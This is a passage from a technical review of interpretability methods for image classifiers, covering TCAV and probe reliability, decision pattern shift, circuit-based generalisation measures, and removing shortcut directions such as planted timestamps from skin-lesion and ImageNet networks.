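Brown and Kvinge (2023), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, made subtle changes to the concept images but not to the Inception network they tested, so its answers to snakes and honeycombs stayed the same. They measured the average size of the concept sensitivity, not the share of positive values. After the changes, scales seemed much less important to the network's recognition of snakes, and corgis seemed important to its recognition of honeycombs.

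Repeating each measurement with 70 sets of random images did not remove the effect, because every run used the same altered concept images. Testing a second network with those images may not reveal the fault either. Changes designed for the Inception network also reduced the apparent importance of stripes for zebras in a MobileNet and, in all but one of the tested blocks, in a vision transformer. Several networks may therefore give the same concept score because they were tested with the same flawed examples.

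These changes were deliberate, but Brown and Kvinge found that ordinary random noise in the concept images also altered TCAV scores. They measured the effect more fully on a related method that uses a CAV to generate pictures of what activates a neuron. The pictures from two clean sets of concept images were 0.26 apart. When noise was added to the concept images, the resulting pictures were 1.14 to 1.21 from the clean ones, not far below the 1.34 to 1.39 for deliberate changes. They infer that natural differences between the concept images and the training data could also distort the results. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and noise of this kind is rare in ordinary photographs.

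### Does the concept classifier itself generalise?

The classifier behind a CAV can memorise its examples or learn a shortcut. Researchers who study language models call such classifiers probes, and they have developed ways to check how much they can infer about the network from a probe's accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second task with meaningless labels. Suppose the real task is to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. The control task assigns a random label to each distinct word and keeps it wherever the word appears, so that "walk" might always be an adjective. Knowledge of grammar is useless here, and the probe has to memorise the words. They define

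selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe reached 97% accuracy on the real task and 95% on the control task, its selectivity would be only two percentage points, and its high accuracy would be poor evidence that the network represents grammar. In experiments with control tasks, linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy, which supports using linear classifiers for CAVs.

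Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, so the task looks little like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy also depends on the activations, not only on the probe as assumed, because it dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a random model instead of the trained one.

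For image concepts, shuffling the labels of individual photographs is too easy a control, because there are no repeated words to memorise and held-out accuracy would be about 50%. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether language models have already seen test questions, suggests a stricter control for any property defined by the difference between two sets of examples, as a CAV's concept is. Besides random labels, it requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences between the sets. If brightness and image resolution alone separate the striped photographs from the random ones 90% of the time, a CAV accuracy of 93% is weak evidence that the layer represents stripes.

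Another baseline is to fit the same concept classifier to a copy of the network with random weights. If the classifier is just as accurate there, the concept was easy to read from the images even without training. *FastCAV* makes a similar comparison by tracking a ResNet-50 as it trains on ImageNet. Average CAV accuracy for textures rose along with test accuracy, and both jumped when the learning rate was cut, so training made textures easier to read. But many things improve together during training, so this does not show that CAV accuracy could predict which of two fully trained networks generalises better.

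These baselines don't show how well concepts can be read from unfamiliar kinds of data. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) looks at a related question, using linear probes to predict image classes from eight places within each layer of a vision transformer. The model has 86 million parameters and was pretrained on the ImageNet-21k photographs. The paper identifies the shift between the pretraining data and the new dataset as the main reason probes do worse in deeper layers. Probes worked best just after the nonlinear function in the feedforward part of a layer when the shift was large, and on the normalised output of the attention part when it was small.

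*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) extends the comparison to 270 pairs of models and datasets. The place inside the feedforward part was best in 64.8% of the pairs, while the output of the whole block, which is the usual choice, was best in only 5.9%. Choosing the best place with hindsight raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. If a CAV has low accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset, the concept may still be readable elsewhere in the network.

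In these experiments, the shift is between the network's pretraining data and the probe's data. A concept classifier faces a further shift if an analyst trains it on one kind of image and applies it to another. A probe can do well under the first shift and fail under the second, for instance by using a background typical of its own training images.

### Why repeated runs disagree

Even with fixed concept images, scores vary with the choice of random images. For a stable TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau advise dividing the random images among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores. For a stable direction, which is useful for removing a concept from a network, for example, they advise using more images in each run. Their theory describes large samples, and small ones can behave differently. In one set of experiments on images, the variance of the CAV rose at first and fell only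 after about 200 random images.

Schnoor and colleagues question the advice to split the images. Each run then has fewer examples and a noisier CAV, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. Under their model of a single input, if a CAV learned from all N examples gives a positive sensitivity with probability Φ(z), a CAV learned from one of s equal batches does so with probability Φ(z/√s).

| True effect of the concept | One CAV from all examples: mean score (variance) | Average of five CAVs: mean score (variance) |
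|---|---|---|
| None (z = 0) | 0.50 (0.250) | 0.50 (0.050) |
| Clearly positive (z = 2) | 0.98 (0.022) | 0.81 (0.030) |

Splitting the examples into batches helps a great deal when the concept has no effect, but when the effect is clear, it makes the score less decisive and, in this example, slightly more variable. Two analysts with the same number of examples could report scores of 0.98 and 0.81 for the same network and concept because they split the examples differently. Comparing scores across networks requires the same number of examples and batches for every network.

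### Checks before comparing networks

Balancing the concept examples addresses an error that repetition cannot remove. Schnoor and colleagues tested this on CUB, where some attributes are much more common in certain species. An ordinary CAV compares all images that have the attribute with all that lack it, so it partly represents those species. The balanced version makes the comparison within each species and then averages over the M species:

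v = (1/M) · Σₘ (μₘ₊ − μₘ₋)

Here μₘ₊ and μₘ₋ are the average activations for species m with and without the attribute. The share of positive sensitivities could differ considerably between the two versions. Adding examples reduced the noise and made the difference easier to see. An analyst could do the same with hospitals or scanners instead of species, as long as each has examples with and without the concept. The method balances only the factors that the analyst has labelled.

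The concept classifier also needs testing on the shifted data. In the scene experiment, this would mean learning the CAV from ADE20k and measuring its accuracy on Pascal, which has the same labels. A large drop in accuracy would show either that the vector relies on something specific to ADE20k or that the network represents the concept differently in the Pascal images. In either case, a change in presence scores between the two collections would not reliably measure a change in the concept's presence.

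Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking for correlated concepts by comparing the cosine similarity between the CAVs of related concepts with what the concepts mean. For example, the CAVs for regular and irregular vessels should not be each other's closest match. They also recommend mapping the spatial norms of CAVs and using CAVs from several layers. In the melanoma network, the CAV for dark borders had its largest norms at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the concept images improved the CAV's accuracy but made the map only slightly more even. The scores for rulers, another possible shortcut, pointed in opposite directions in two layers whose CAV accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, so they did not show whether the network used rulers.

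Several random sets are still necessary to measure the noise from the comparison images, but the concept images need to vary too. Suppose ten networks have TCAV scores for a scanner between 0.6 and 0.8, and a second, equally reasonable set of scanner images changes the scores by about 0.2. If all ten scores shift together, the ranking of the networks stays the same and could still be compared with their accuracy, but if they shift independently, the ranking depends largely on which images the analyst chose.

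## Measuring the same networks on several datasets

An analyst can also keep the concept examples fixed and change the test images. This comes closer to measuring generalisation, because any change in the score then comes from how the network responds to the new images. *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores* (Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to 48 networks that distinguish melanomas from nevi (harmless moles).

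### Forty-eight skin-lesion networks

They trained 16 architectures on each of three image collections: BCN20000 from Barcelona (4,639 images), HAM10000 (4,699 images) and MSK from a cancer centre in the United States (1,847 images). Each architecture was based on VGG16, VGG19, Inception-v3 or ResNet-50, which are all common image networks. They then measured every network's concept scores on all three collections.

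The eight concepts came from a checklist that dermatologists use. Three suggest a nevus: a typical pigment network (an even grid of lines), regular streaks, and regular dots and globules. The other five suggest melanoma: the irregular versions of those three, a blue-whitish veil, and regression structures such as greyish dots. The concept examples came from a fourth collection with expert labels, which had between 96 and 392 images of each concept.

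For each concept and network, Schwinghammer and colleagues trained 20 linear classifiers on different splits of these examples. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of concept images that the classifier finds. The average was 0.705, compared with 0.51 for classifiers trained on random labels, so the classifiers could detect the concepts, though far from perfectly.

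Eight concepts, two classes and 20 runs give 320 TCAV scores for one network on one dataset. To summarise them, Schwinghammer and colleagues introduced the concept detection score. It is an average over concepts and runs, in which each TCAV score contributes

TCAV score, if the concept suggests the class

1 − TCAV score, if the concept suggests the other class

For example, if regular streaks have a TCAV score of 0.9 for nevi and 0.2 for melanomas, they contribute 0.9 and 0.8. A concept detection score of 1 means that every concept affects the output in the direction a dermatologist would expect. Despite its name, the score does not measure whether the concepts are in the test images, because it includes sensitivities but not presence scores.

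Each network has four such scores, one for each combination of concept group and image class. The median scores of networks trained on the same collection differed little between test collections, by 0.022 on average and 0.054 at most. Individual networks varied more, as measured by the difference between each network's highest and lowest score.

| Training collection | Median difference, across the four scores | Largest difference for any network |
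|---|---|---|
| BCN20000 | 0.018 to 0.026 | 0.096 |
| HAM10000 | 0.013 to 0.029 | 0.238 |
| MSK | 0.021 to 0.030 | 0.106 |

Schwinghammer and colleagues conclude that the networks can apply their concept knowledge to new domains, although their predictive ability generalises poorly.

### How much accuracy such networks lose

Only the first half of that conclusion rests on their own measurements. They did not correlate the concept scores with the accuracy of the 48 networks. For the loss of accuracy, they cite *Domain shifts in dermoscopic skin cancer datasets*, in which Fogelberg, Chamarthi and colleagues (2023) trained a single architecture, a ResNet-50, on HAM10000 only.

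Fogelberg and colleagues plotted their results without giving the numbers, but a companion study by Chamarthi, Maron and colleagues (2023), *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification*, gives numbers for the same design. The network was trained on HAM10000 images of lesions on the torso or limbs of patients over 30. On comparable patients in the other collections, its AUC was 0.65 for BCN20000 and 0.51, barely better than guessing, for MSK. The study gives no AUC for unseen HAM10000 images of the same type, so the size of the drop is unknown.

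The network's AUC also varied within HAM10000. It was 0.82 for lesions on palms and soles, 0.74 for the head and neck, and 0.65 for patients aged 30 or under. The network can therefore perform as poorly on a new group of patients at a familiar clinic as on the usual group at an unfamiliar clinic.

Fogelberg and colleagues also measured how far each collection was from HAM10000, using the similarity of image features in a pretrained network and a statistical distance between the images themselves. By both measures, BCN20000 was further away than MSK, yet the AUC was lower on MSK. A score that measured only how unfamiliar the images were would therefore have put the two collections in the wrong order, perhaps because the MSK lesions are harder to classify.

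### Robust concepts or an insensitive score

On a favourable interpretation of Schwinghammer and colleagues' results, the networks may respond to streaks and pigment in the same way at every clinic and lose accuracy for some other reason, such as a shortcut that is not among the eight concepts. Network A from the earlier worked example behaves this way, since its sensitivity to the object never changes while its accuracy depends on the background. Even then, the stable score would provide no information about the loss of accuracy.

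The less favourable interpretation is that the score could hardly have changed, whatever happened to the networks. The CAVs came from the fourth collection and stayed fixed, so the test images could affect a TCAV score only by changing the sign of a sensitivity. If only linear operations follow the chosen layer, the test images cannot change the sign either.

Whether this applies to the 48 networks can only be inferred, because Schwinghammer and colleagues split each network at the first regularisation or flattening layer after the last convolutional layer but do not describe the layers after the split. In a standard ResNet-50 or Inception-v3, the convolutions are followed only by average pooling, which is linear, and one linear layer. The standard VGG16 and VGG19 have further nonlinear layers, so the result would not apply to them. But the 16 architectures are built on only four base networks,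 so those that share a base must differ in some other way, possibly in these final layers.

Exact linearity cannot be the explanation for every network. A network that was exactly linear after the split would have a difference of zero, and where the table shows a median above zero, at most eight of the 16 networks in the group can have had a difference of zero. The remaining networks may still have been nearly linear after the split, as Aslam and colleagues' results for the last few layers suggest.

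Averaging can also hide changes. Suppose the three nevus concepts have TCAV scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 at one clinic and 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 at another. The average is 0.7 at both clinics, although the score for every concept differs.

A comparison with vectors trained on random labels would help to decide between the two interpretations. If their TCAV scores are just as stable across the collections, the stability comes from the layer and not from the dermatological concepts. Schwinghammer and colleagues computed scores for such vectors and found averages close to 0.5, but they did not report whether the scores were less stable than those of the concept vectors.

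Chamarthi and colleagues used eight methods to adapt a network to a new clinic using unlabelled images from that clinic. The best method raised the AUC on BCN20000 from 0.65 to 0.78. These networks could provide a further test, because a concept score that tracks generalisation should differ between the adapted networks and the original one.

A score that hardly changes within a network could still help to choose between networks. Networks trained on BCN20000 had the highest concept detection scores overall, and those trained on MSK had the lowest. Schwinghammer and colleagues recommend studying whether networks with higher scores are also more accurate. Their 48 networks and three labelled test collections provide enough data for a first answer.

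### Decision pattern shift

Other measures of a network's internal workings do change when accuracy falls. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, measure how much each channel of a convolutional layer contributes to the score of the correct class. A channel is a map of one feature's activations across the image. For channel j,

pⱼ(x) = wⱼ(x) · āⱼ(x)

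where āⱼ is the channel's average activation over the image and wⱼ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel. The list of all these contributions is the image's decision pattern p(x). Its shift is the cosine distance from p̄, the average pattern of the training images in the same class:

shift(x) = 1 − cos(p(x), p̄)

The shift is 0 if the two patterns point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. For example, if the average pattern is (4, 3) and a test image has the pattern (0, 5), the cosine is 15/25, so the shift is 0.4.

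Unlike concept sensitivity, the decision pattern includes the factor āⱼ. When only a linear layer follows, the gradient is the same for every image but the activations vary, so the decision pattern can still change with the data.

The calculation below uses the two small networks to show what this adds. It treats a₁ and a₂ as channels and averages the shift over each test set.

| Test data | Network A (a₁ + 3a₂): accuracy | Network A: average shift | Network B (a₁): accuracy | Network B: average shift |
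|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background matches the label in 95% of inputs | 95.1% | 0.13 | 84.1% | 0.32 |
| Background independent of the label | 51.1% | 0.91 | 84.1% | 0.32 |
| Background always the opposite of the label | 2.3% | 1.78 | 84.1% | 0.32 |

The shift rises as network A fails, while the TCAV scores stay the same in all three rows. But on ordinary test data the shift makes A look better, even though A relies on the shortcut. This is because the shift tracks accuracy on whatever data the analyst supplies, and A is more accurate on this data.

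Deng and colleagues compared the shift with the generalisation gap in trained networks. They define the gap for one image as its loss minus the average training loss of its class. They tested VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet networks on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and 50 classes of ImageNet. The correlation between the shift and the gap was at least 0.78 for single images and nearly always above 0.8. The two were also correlated when averaged over classes and over whole datasets.

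Part of this correlation follows from how the quantities are defined. With a linear last layer, the contributions add up to the score of the correct class, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, and the loss is computed from the probability of that class. Deng and colleagues use this fact and a Taylor expansion of the loss to derive the link between the two. The cosine ignores the length of the pattern, so the match is not exact. For example, the shift between the patterns (4, 3) and (0.4, 0.3) is zero, although the contributions in the second add up to only a tenth as much.

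The measure also needs the correct label of every test image. Someone who has the labels can compute the loss directly, so the shift is more useful for diagnosing errors than for predicting them. Using the predicted class instead would remove this requirement but could hide the error. For example, on an input of class +1, network A may detect the object clearly (a₁ = 1) while the background indicates the other class (a₂ = −1). The shift is then 1.80 relative to the correct class, but only 0.20 relative to the class that the network wrongly predicts.

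Simple activations may do about as well overall, since Deng and colleagues found a comparable correlation with the gap when they replaced the contributions with the average activations in their appendix. They argue that decision patterns are still more selective. In one comparison, nearly 40% of correctly classified test images had a large shift in activations but a small shift in contributions. This supports weighting the activations by their effect on the output, since many changes inside a network are harmless.

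### What decision patterns show about a shortcut

Deng and colleagues also examined the shifts of individual images in a VGG16 they trained on CIFAR-10. They corrupted the test images with snow, blur or reduced contrast, which lowered accuracy by about 25%, 50% and 70%. As accuracy fell, fewer images had shifts near zero and more had large ones.

For the shortcut test, they used handwritten digits whose colour was strongly correlated with the digit in training but not in testing. The distribution of shifts had several separate peaks, one near zero. Their explanation is that the network had learned a different decision pattern for each colour, so the randomly coloured digits fell into groups.

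Network A does the same on a small scale. When background and label are independent, inputs with a matching background have an average shift of about 0.04, while the others average about 1.78. However, any test set made up of easy and difficult groups might produce several peaks, so they don't prove that a network uses a shortcut. The peaks appeared in test data from which the experimenters had already removed the link between colour and digit, and on such data a drop in accuracy would also reveal the problem. The shifts add information about which images and channels are involved.

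The measure can also miss a moderate loss of accuracy. On STL-10, a separate collection of similar photographs, the distribution stayed close to the one for ordinary test images, although accuracy was somewhat lower (by less than 20%). Errors in the training labels also weaken the measure, because they distort the average pattern. When Deng and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-100, the measure's correlation with the gap fell from 0.930 to 0.855.

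### Comparing circuits

A circuit is a map of the connections inside a network that matter for a particular behaviour, with a weight for each connection. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits in vision transformers for two tasks that people often confuse: choosing the best of several networks for new data, and monitoring a single network after deployment. Its measure for each task needs images from the new data but no labels.

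Peng and colleagues propose Dependency Depth Bias for choosing between networks, based on the depth at which a network's internal dependencies lie. For monitoring, they propose the Circuit Shift Score, which is the distance between a network's circuit on familiar data and its circuit on new data. They report that the two measures correlated better with performance on new data than existing proxies did, by an average of 13.4% and 34.1% respectively.

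The supplement to *Inside-Out* defines several versions of the distance. One treats the connection weights as two long vectors, e₁ and e₂, and takes their cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (e₁ · e₂) / (|e₁| |e₂|)

This is the formula for decision pattern shift, applied to connections instead of channels. Another version keeps only the strongest connections and measures how many the two circuits share:

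distance = 1 − (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit)

If each circuit has 100 connections and 80 are in both, the distance is 1 − 80/120, or 0.33.

On the PACS dataset, Dependency Depth Bias ranks networks only slightly better than their accuracy on the kind of data they were trained on, despite its larger average gain over simple proxies. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, so a network can train on one style and be tested on another. Averaging the supplement's results over the 12 possible pairs of styles gives a rank correlation of 0.90 for the best version of Dependency Depth Bias and 0.88 for accuracy on the training style. The circuit measure has a larger advantage when a straight line is fitted to each, explaining 86% of the variation in accuracy compared with 77%.

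The choice of networks helps explain why both correlations are so high. Some networks started from random weights and others from weights pretrained on very large image collections. In PACS, the networks that started from random weights averaged 48% accuracy on the familiar style and 20% on the others, while those pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet averaged 97% and 68%. Almost any measure that tracks the quality of pretraining would correlate with accuracy across such a group.

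Choosing between good networks is harder. Networks that started from OpenAI's CLIP averaged 92% accuracy on the familiar style, five points below the ImageNet networks, but 70% on the other styles, two points above them. Accuracy on the familiar style ranks the two groups in the wrong order for generalisation, so an internal measure would be most useful here.

The supplement on the Circuit Shift Score describes testing one network per dataset on many shifted test sets. Not all of these test sets are independent. The nine for PACS come from randomly splitting each of three styles into thirds, and 25 of the 27 for ImageNet use the same five corruptions at five levels of severity. The Camelyon17 tests are more varied, with 34 tissue slides from five hospitals, three of which supplied no training data.

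Using the score as an alarm also requires a threshold. Peng and colleagues set it with images altered by effects such as cartoon, outline, embossing, noise, fog and blur. These alterations resemble the changes of style in PACS, but not the change at a hospital where a familiar scanner is no longer associated with fractures.

### A second test of the circuit measures

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (September 2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tested these two measures against one of their own. They used 48 networks, combining four architectures, four training methods and three forms of regularisation. For PACS, they trained the networks on three styles and tested them on the fourth. Office-Home and DomainNet are larger collections of the same type.

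Their Circuit Alignment Score compares the circuits for each class across the training domains:

score = average similarity between circuits for the same class − average similarity between circuits for different classes

For example, the circuits for dogs in photographs and in cartoons might have a similarity of 0.8, those for horses 0.7, and the two dog–horse pairs 0.3 and 0.2. The same-animal average is 0.75 and the dog–horse average is 0.25, so the score is 0.5. A high score means that the network recognises dogs in much the same way in every style, and differently from horses. Calculating the score requires no images from the new domain.

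The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with accuracy on the new domain.

| Measure | Needs images from the new domain | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score, all networks | No | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Circuit Alignment Score, vision transformers | No | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Circuit Shift Score, vision transformers | Yes | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
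| Dependency Depth Bias, vision transformers | Yes | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training domains | No | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The measures from *Inside-Out* therefore also worked when another group tested them, which counts in their favour. On DomainNet, however, Dependency Depth Bias was no better than ordinary accuracy. The Circuit Shift Score was also better at ranking networks than at estimating their accuracy, where its average error on DomainNet was 10 percentage points. If the rows for vision transformers include only the transformers among the 48 networks, each row is based on 12 networks, too few for small differences to mean much.

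Banerjee and colleagues call their score provably consistent, but the proof covers less than this suggests. Suppose one network's true average score is higher than another's by m, and the difference varies between domains with variance σ². The chance that a sample of M domains puts the two in the wrong order is then at most

σ² / (M · m²)

If m and σ are both 0.1 and there are three domains, as in PACS, this guarantees only that the chance is at most one in three. The result is also about the order of the scores. Banerjee and colleagues assumed that a higher score goes with higher accuracy, and they checked this on their 48 networks but did not prove it. With a single training domain, the correlation with accuracy was only about 0.39 to 0.52.

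### Similarity of activations

Many researchers compare networks by the geometry of their activations, meaning which inputs lie close together or far apart. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) test whether two sets of activations place the same pairs of inputs near each other. SVCCA finds combinations of activations in one set that correlate with combinations in the other.

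On PACS, Banerjee and colleagues found a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.58 for CKA, 0.23 for SVCCA and 0.14 for RSA. They argue that such measures must fail, because two networks can produce the same activations through different circuits. In a simpler version of the problem, networks A and B share a layer and differ only in how they use it.

A measure of generalisation should not separate two networks that give the same answer to every possible input, because they have the same accuracy on every dataset. Banerjee and colleagues therefore go too far when they require a good measure to distinguish networks that compute the same function through different circuits. Their argument holds only for networks that agree on familiar data and disagree elsewhere.

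The comparison also puts the geometric measures at a disadvantage, because Banerjee and colleagues applied them to numerical summaries of the circuits instead of the activations they were designed for. Deng and colleagues found that plain activation shifts correlated well with the generalisation gap, which suggests that activations can carry more information about errors than these low numbers imply, at least when the analyst knows the correct labels.

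### Concepts as interactions between parts of the input

Quanshi Zhang, who worked on decision pattern shift, also leads a group that has defined concepts without directions or concept examples. In its work from 2023 to 2025, a concept is an interaction between parts of the input, such as a wheel and a headlight that together raise the score for "car" by more than they do separately. The group hides parts of the input and records the output. If v(T) is the output when only the parts in T are visible, the interaction among the parts in a set S is

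I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S and the vertical bars mean the number of parts. Suppose the score for "car" is 0 with both parts hidden, 1 with only the wheel visible, 1 with only the headlight and 5 with both. The interaction is then 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3.

The group asks which interactions a network uses on both training and test data, and finds that simple ones, which involve few parts, tend to carry over better than complex ones. This is closer to a direct study of generalisation than a TCAV score is, because it compares what the network computes on the two sets of data. The interactions also come from the network's behaviour, so there are no concept photographs to bias them, although the result depends on how the analyst hides the parts. However, an interaction has no name, so a person has to work out what it means. A CAV avoids this problem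 because the analyst chooses a recognisable concept first and then tests whether the network responds to it.

However, an interaction can carry over to test data without being legitimate. A hospital tag covers a few small parts of a radiograph, so it could produce a simple interaction that recurs in every image with the tag. If the test images come from the same hospital, that interaction will carry over to them.

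### Why a correlation does not show that a measure detects shortcuts

Decision patterns and circuits both record how strongly each part of the network contributes on particular data and compare this with its contributions on other data, which the concept detection score does not do. A TCAV score keeps only the sign of each sensitivity and has no reference pattern from which to measure a change. A CAV-based measure could take the same approach as decision patterns and circuits by multiplying each input's sensitivity by its presence score and comparing the results with those for the training images.

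A measure can correlate strongly with accuracy without showing why a network fails. Snow, blur and a reversed shortcut all disturb a network's internal workings and make it less accurate, so a measure of disturbance will rise whichever of them is the cause.

The correlation is even less informative about a shortcut that still works. If a hospital tag marks the same class in every training domain, a network can use the same circuit for that class in all of them. The circuits for the class will then be similar across domains and different from those for other classes, which raises the Circuit Alignment Score. A network that relied on the tag could therefore get a high score until it was given images without one. The supplement to *Inside-Out* uses two standard shortcut datasets, coloured digits and Waterbirds, to compare methods of finding circuits, but doesn't test whether the circuits reveal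 the shortcut.

Rane and colleagues' ten melanoma networks would allow a more demanding test, because they differ in how often an artificial microscope lens appeared with melanoma in their training images. An experimenter could apply each measure to images in which the lens still appears with melanoma, and check whether the measure predicts how much accuracy each network loses on images without the lens.

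## Removing a concept direction and testing the network again

Testing whether a measure predicts lost accuracy requires a series of networks, but an experimenter with only one can suppress the concept direction for a suspected shortcut and test the network again. If accuracy rises on data where the shortcut misleads, the network was relying on something along that direction.

High CAV accuracy does not show that a network uses a concept, because the network may carry information that it never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, on data where properties such as tense did not help with the task. Classifiers could still predict these properties from the encoders' activations. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, but in artificial tasks the encoders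 also carried properties that varied at random.

Networks A and B from the first worked example share a layer, so the background is equally readable in both, but an intervention can show which of them uses it. Setting a₂ to 0 for every input reduces both outputs to a₁. When the background is independent of the label, this raises A's accuracy from 51.1% to 84.1% and leaves B's at 84.1%, so only A was using the background. On ordinary data, where the background helps, the same change lowers A's accuracy from 95.1% to 84.1%, so a successful correction can make a network look worse on an i.i.d. test.

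### Projecting the direction out

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced two corrections based on CAVs. Projection inserts a step after the chosen layer that replaces each activation a with

a′ = a − (a · v)v + (z · v)v

where v is the CAV scaled to length one and z is a reference point, usually the average activation of images without the shortcut. Afterwards, every input has the same presence score, z · v, and nothing has changed at right angles to v. For example, the activation (2, 1) has a presence score of 2 along the CAV (0.6, 0.8). If the reference score is 0.5, projection moves the activation to (1.1, −0.2).

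When only linear operations follow the layer, projection changes the class score by

S(x) · (z · v − a · v)

which is the concept sensitivity times the change in presence. An analyst could calculate this without intervening. The new information comes from testing the altered network on labelled data where the shortcut misleads.

The result also depends on the reference point z. If z came from inputs with background −1, every input to network A would get that background. A's output would then be a₁ − 3, so its answer would almost always be −1. Anders and colleagues designed projection for a shortcut that appears in only one class, where images without the shortcut are a sensible reference. They also call it a strong assumption that all other concepts lie at right angles to v.

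The other correction, augmentation, adds the shortcut to activations from other training images and retrains the later layers, so the shortcut no longer distinguishes the classes.

### Penalising sensitivity during fine-tuning

Projection leaves the rest of the network as it was. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, instead retrain the later layers with an extra term in the loss:

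loss = classification loss + λ · (∇[m · h(a)] · v)²

Here h(a) is the list of class scores, m is a list with one number per class, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If m selects a single class, the penalty is that class's squared concept sensitivity. To correct all classes, Dreyer and colleagues randomly set each entry of m to +1 or −1 for every image. If two classes have sensitivities of 2 and −2, setting m to (1, 1) would give no penalty because the sensitivities cancel. With random signs, the average penalty is 8. They freeze the layers up to the CAV because retraining them could change what v represents.

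Penalising a network's use of a feature for only one class is useful when another class needs that feature. Dreyer and colleagues planted a timestamp in ImageNet photographs of the tench, a fish. Projection and augmentation reduced accuracy on related classes such as "digital clock", but a penalty applied only to "tench" did not.

They also planted a hidden message in the pixel values of one class of skin images. The table gives accuracy on clean test images and then accuracy when every test image contains the message.

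| Network | No correction | Projection | Sensitivity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.2%, 34.9% | 75.1%, 49.0% | 74.3%, 57.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 81.8%, 56.8% | 60.8%, 59.9% | 78.5%, 71.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2%, 62.9% | 19.7%, 29.6% | 78.7%, 75.6% |

All the networks had the same ten epochs of fine-tuning, so extra training does not explain the differences. The penalty recovered much of the lost accuracy in all three, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 6 percentage points. Projection made the EfficientNet nearly useless, probably because the message's direction also carried useful features and the later layers could not adapt to its removal.

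The penalty also worked on a shortcut that occurs naturally in the data. In the CelebA photographs, people with visible collars are less often blond, and a ResNet-18 predicted hair colour correctly for only 58.3% of people with collars. The penalty raised this to 75.3% and lowered accuracy on the clean test set from 96.8% to 95.8%.

TCAV scores were only loosely related to these recoveries. For EfficientNet with the timestamp, augmentation gave 69.9% accuracy on timestamped images and a TCAV score of 0.90. A method that penalises attention to marked pixels gave a score of 0.66, closer to the neutral value of 0.5, but only 59.1% accuracy. Choosing between these two corrected networks by TCAV score would therefore have favoured the one that was less accurate on timestamped images.

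The penalty could hide a shortcut without removing it. The earlier network with 3·tanh(5a₂) relies fully on the background, but it would incur almost no penalty because its sensitivity is only 0.003. Anders and colleagues raise a similar concern about corrections that add an explanation to the loss, because a network's explanations can change while its predictions stay the same. The accuracy gains on images with the artifact are therefore better evidence than the lower sensitivity that the network relies less on the shortcut.

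### Pattern CAVs and classifier CAVs

Both corrections depend on the direction of v. Pahde and colleagues compared the pattern CAV, which follows the difference between the average activations of images with and without the concept, with CAVs from four kinds of linear classifier. They measured the true direction of a planted artifact by recording how the activations changed when they added it to an image. In VGG-16, the pattern CAV was closer to this direction in every convolutional layer, but the classifier CAVs separated the two sets of images better.

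They then applied the sensitivity penalty with each kind of CAV. The artifacts were extra brightness in hand radiographs, a timestamp in 1% of melanoma images, and real band-aids in some skin images. Each cell lists accuracy on test images with the artifact for three networks: uncorrected, corrected with a support vector machine's CAV, and corrected with a pattern CAV.

| Network | Planted brightness | Planted timestamp | Real band-aids |
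|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 50%, 70%, 75% | 28%, 36%, 69% | 75%, 78%, 79% |
| ResNet-50 | 48%, 55%, 59% | 51%, 68%, 71% | 82%, 83%, 83% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 46%, 75%, 75% | 55%, 65%, 72% | 83%, 83%, 83% |
| Vision transformer | 38%, 48%, 61% | 67%, 61%, 73% | 82%, 82%, 82% |

The largest improvement was for the timestamp in VGG-16. Even after correction, an attribution method assigned 26% of the relevance to the timestamp, down from 62%, so the network still used it to some extent. The pattern CAV's advantage also did not hold in every comparison. For brightness in the vision transformer, logistic regression reached 62% and the pattern CAV 61%.

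Pattern CAVs lowered accuracy on clean images by at most two points. The support vector machine's CAV lowered it from 78% to 69% for VGG-16 on the radiographs, so a poor direction can reduce accuracy on the task while partly correcting the shortcut.

The band-aid results are the least encouraging. EfficientNet's accuracy was 88% on clean images and 83% on images with band-aids, and no CAV recovered any of those five points. Pahde and colleagues attribute the small differences to the band-aids' small effect on the network. They had pasted the band-aids onto test images, so some of the loss may have occurred because the band-aids hid skin, rather than because the network relied on a shortcut.

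### Correction with eight counterexamples

Delzer and Bender tested the corrections under much harsher conditions. They built eight datasets in which one or two combinations of class and shortcut each made up only 1% of the images. Each of these rare groups had eight training images and two validation images. A ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles, had a natural link between size and class, and at least 93 training images per group.

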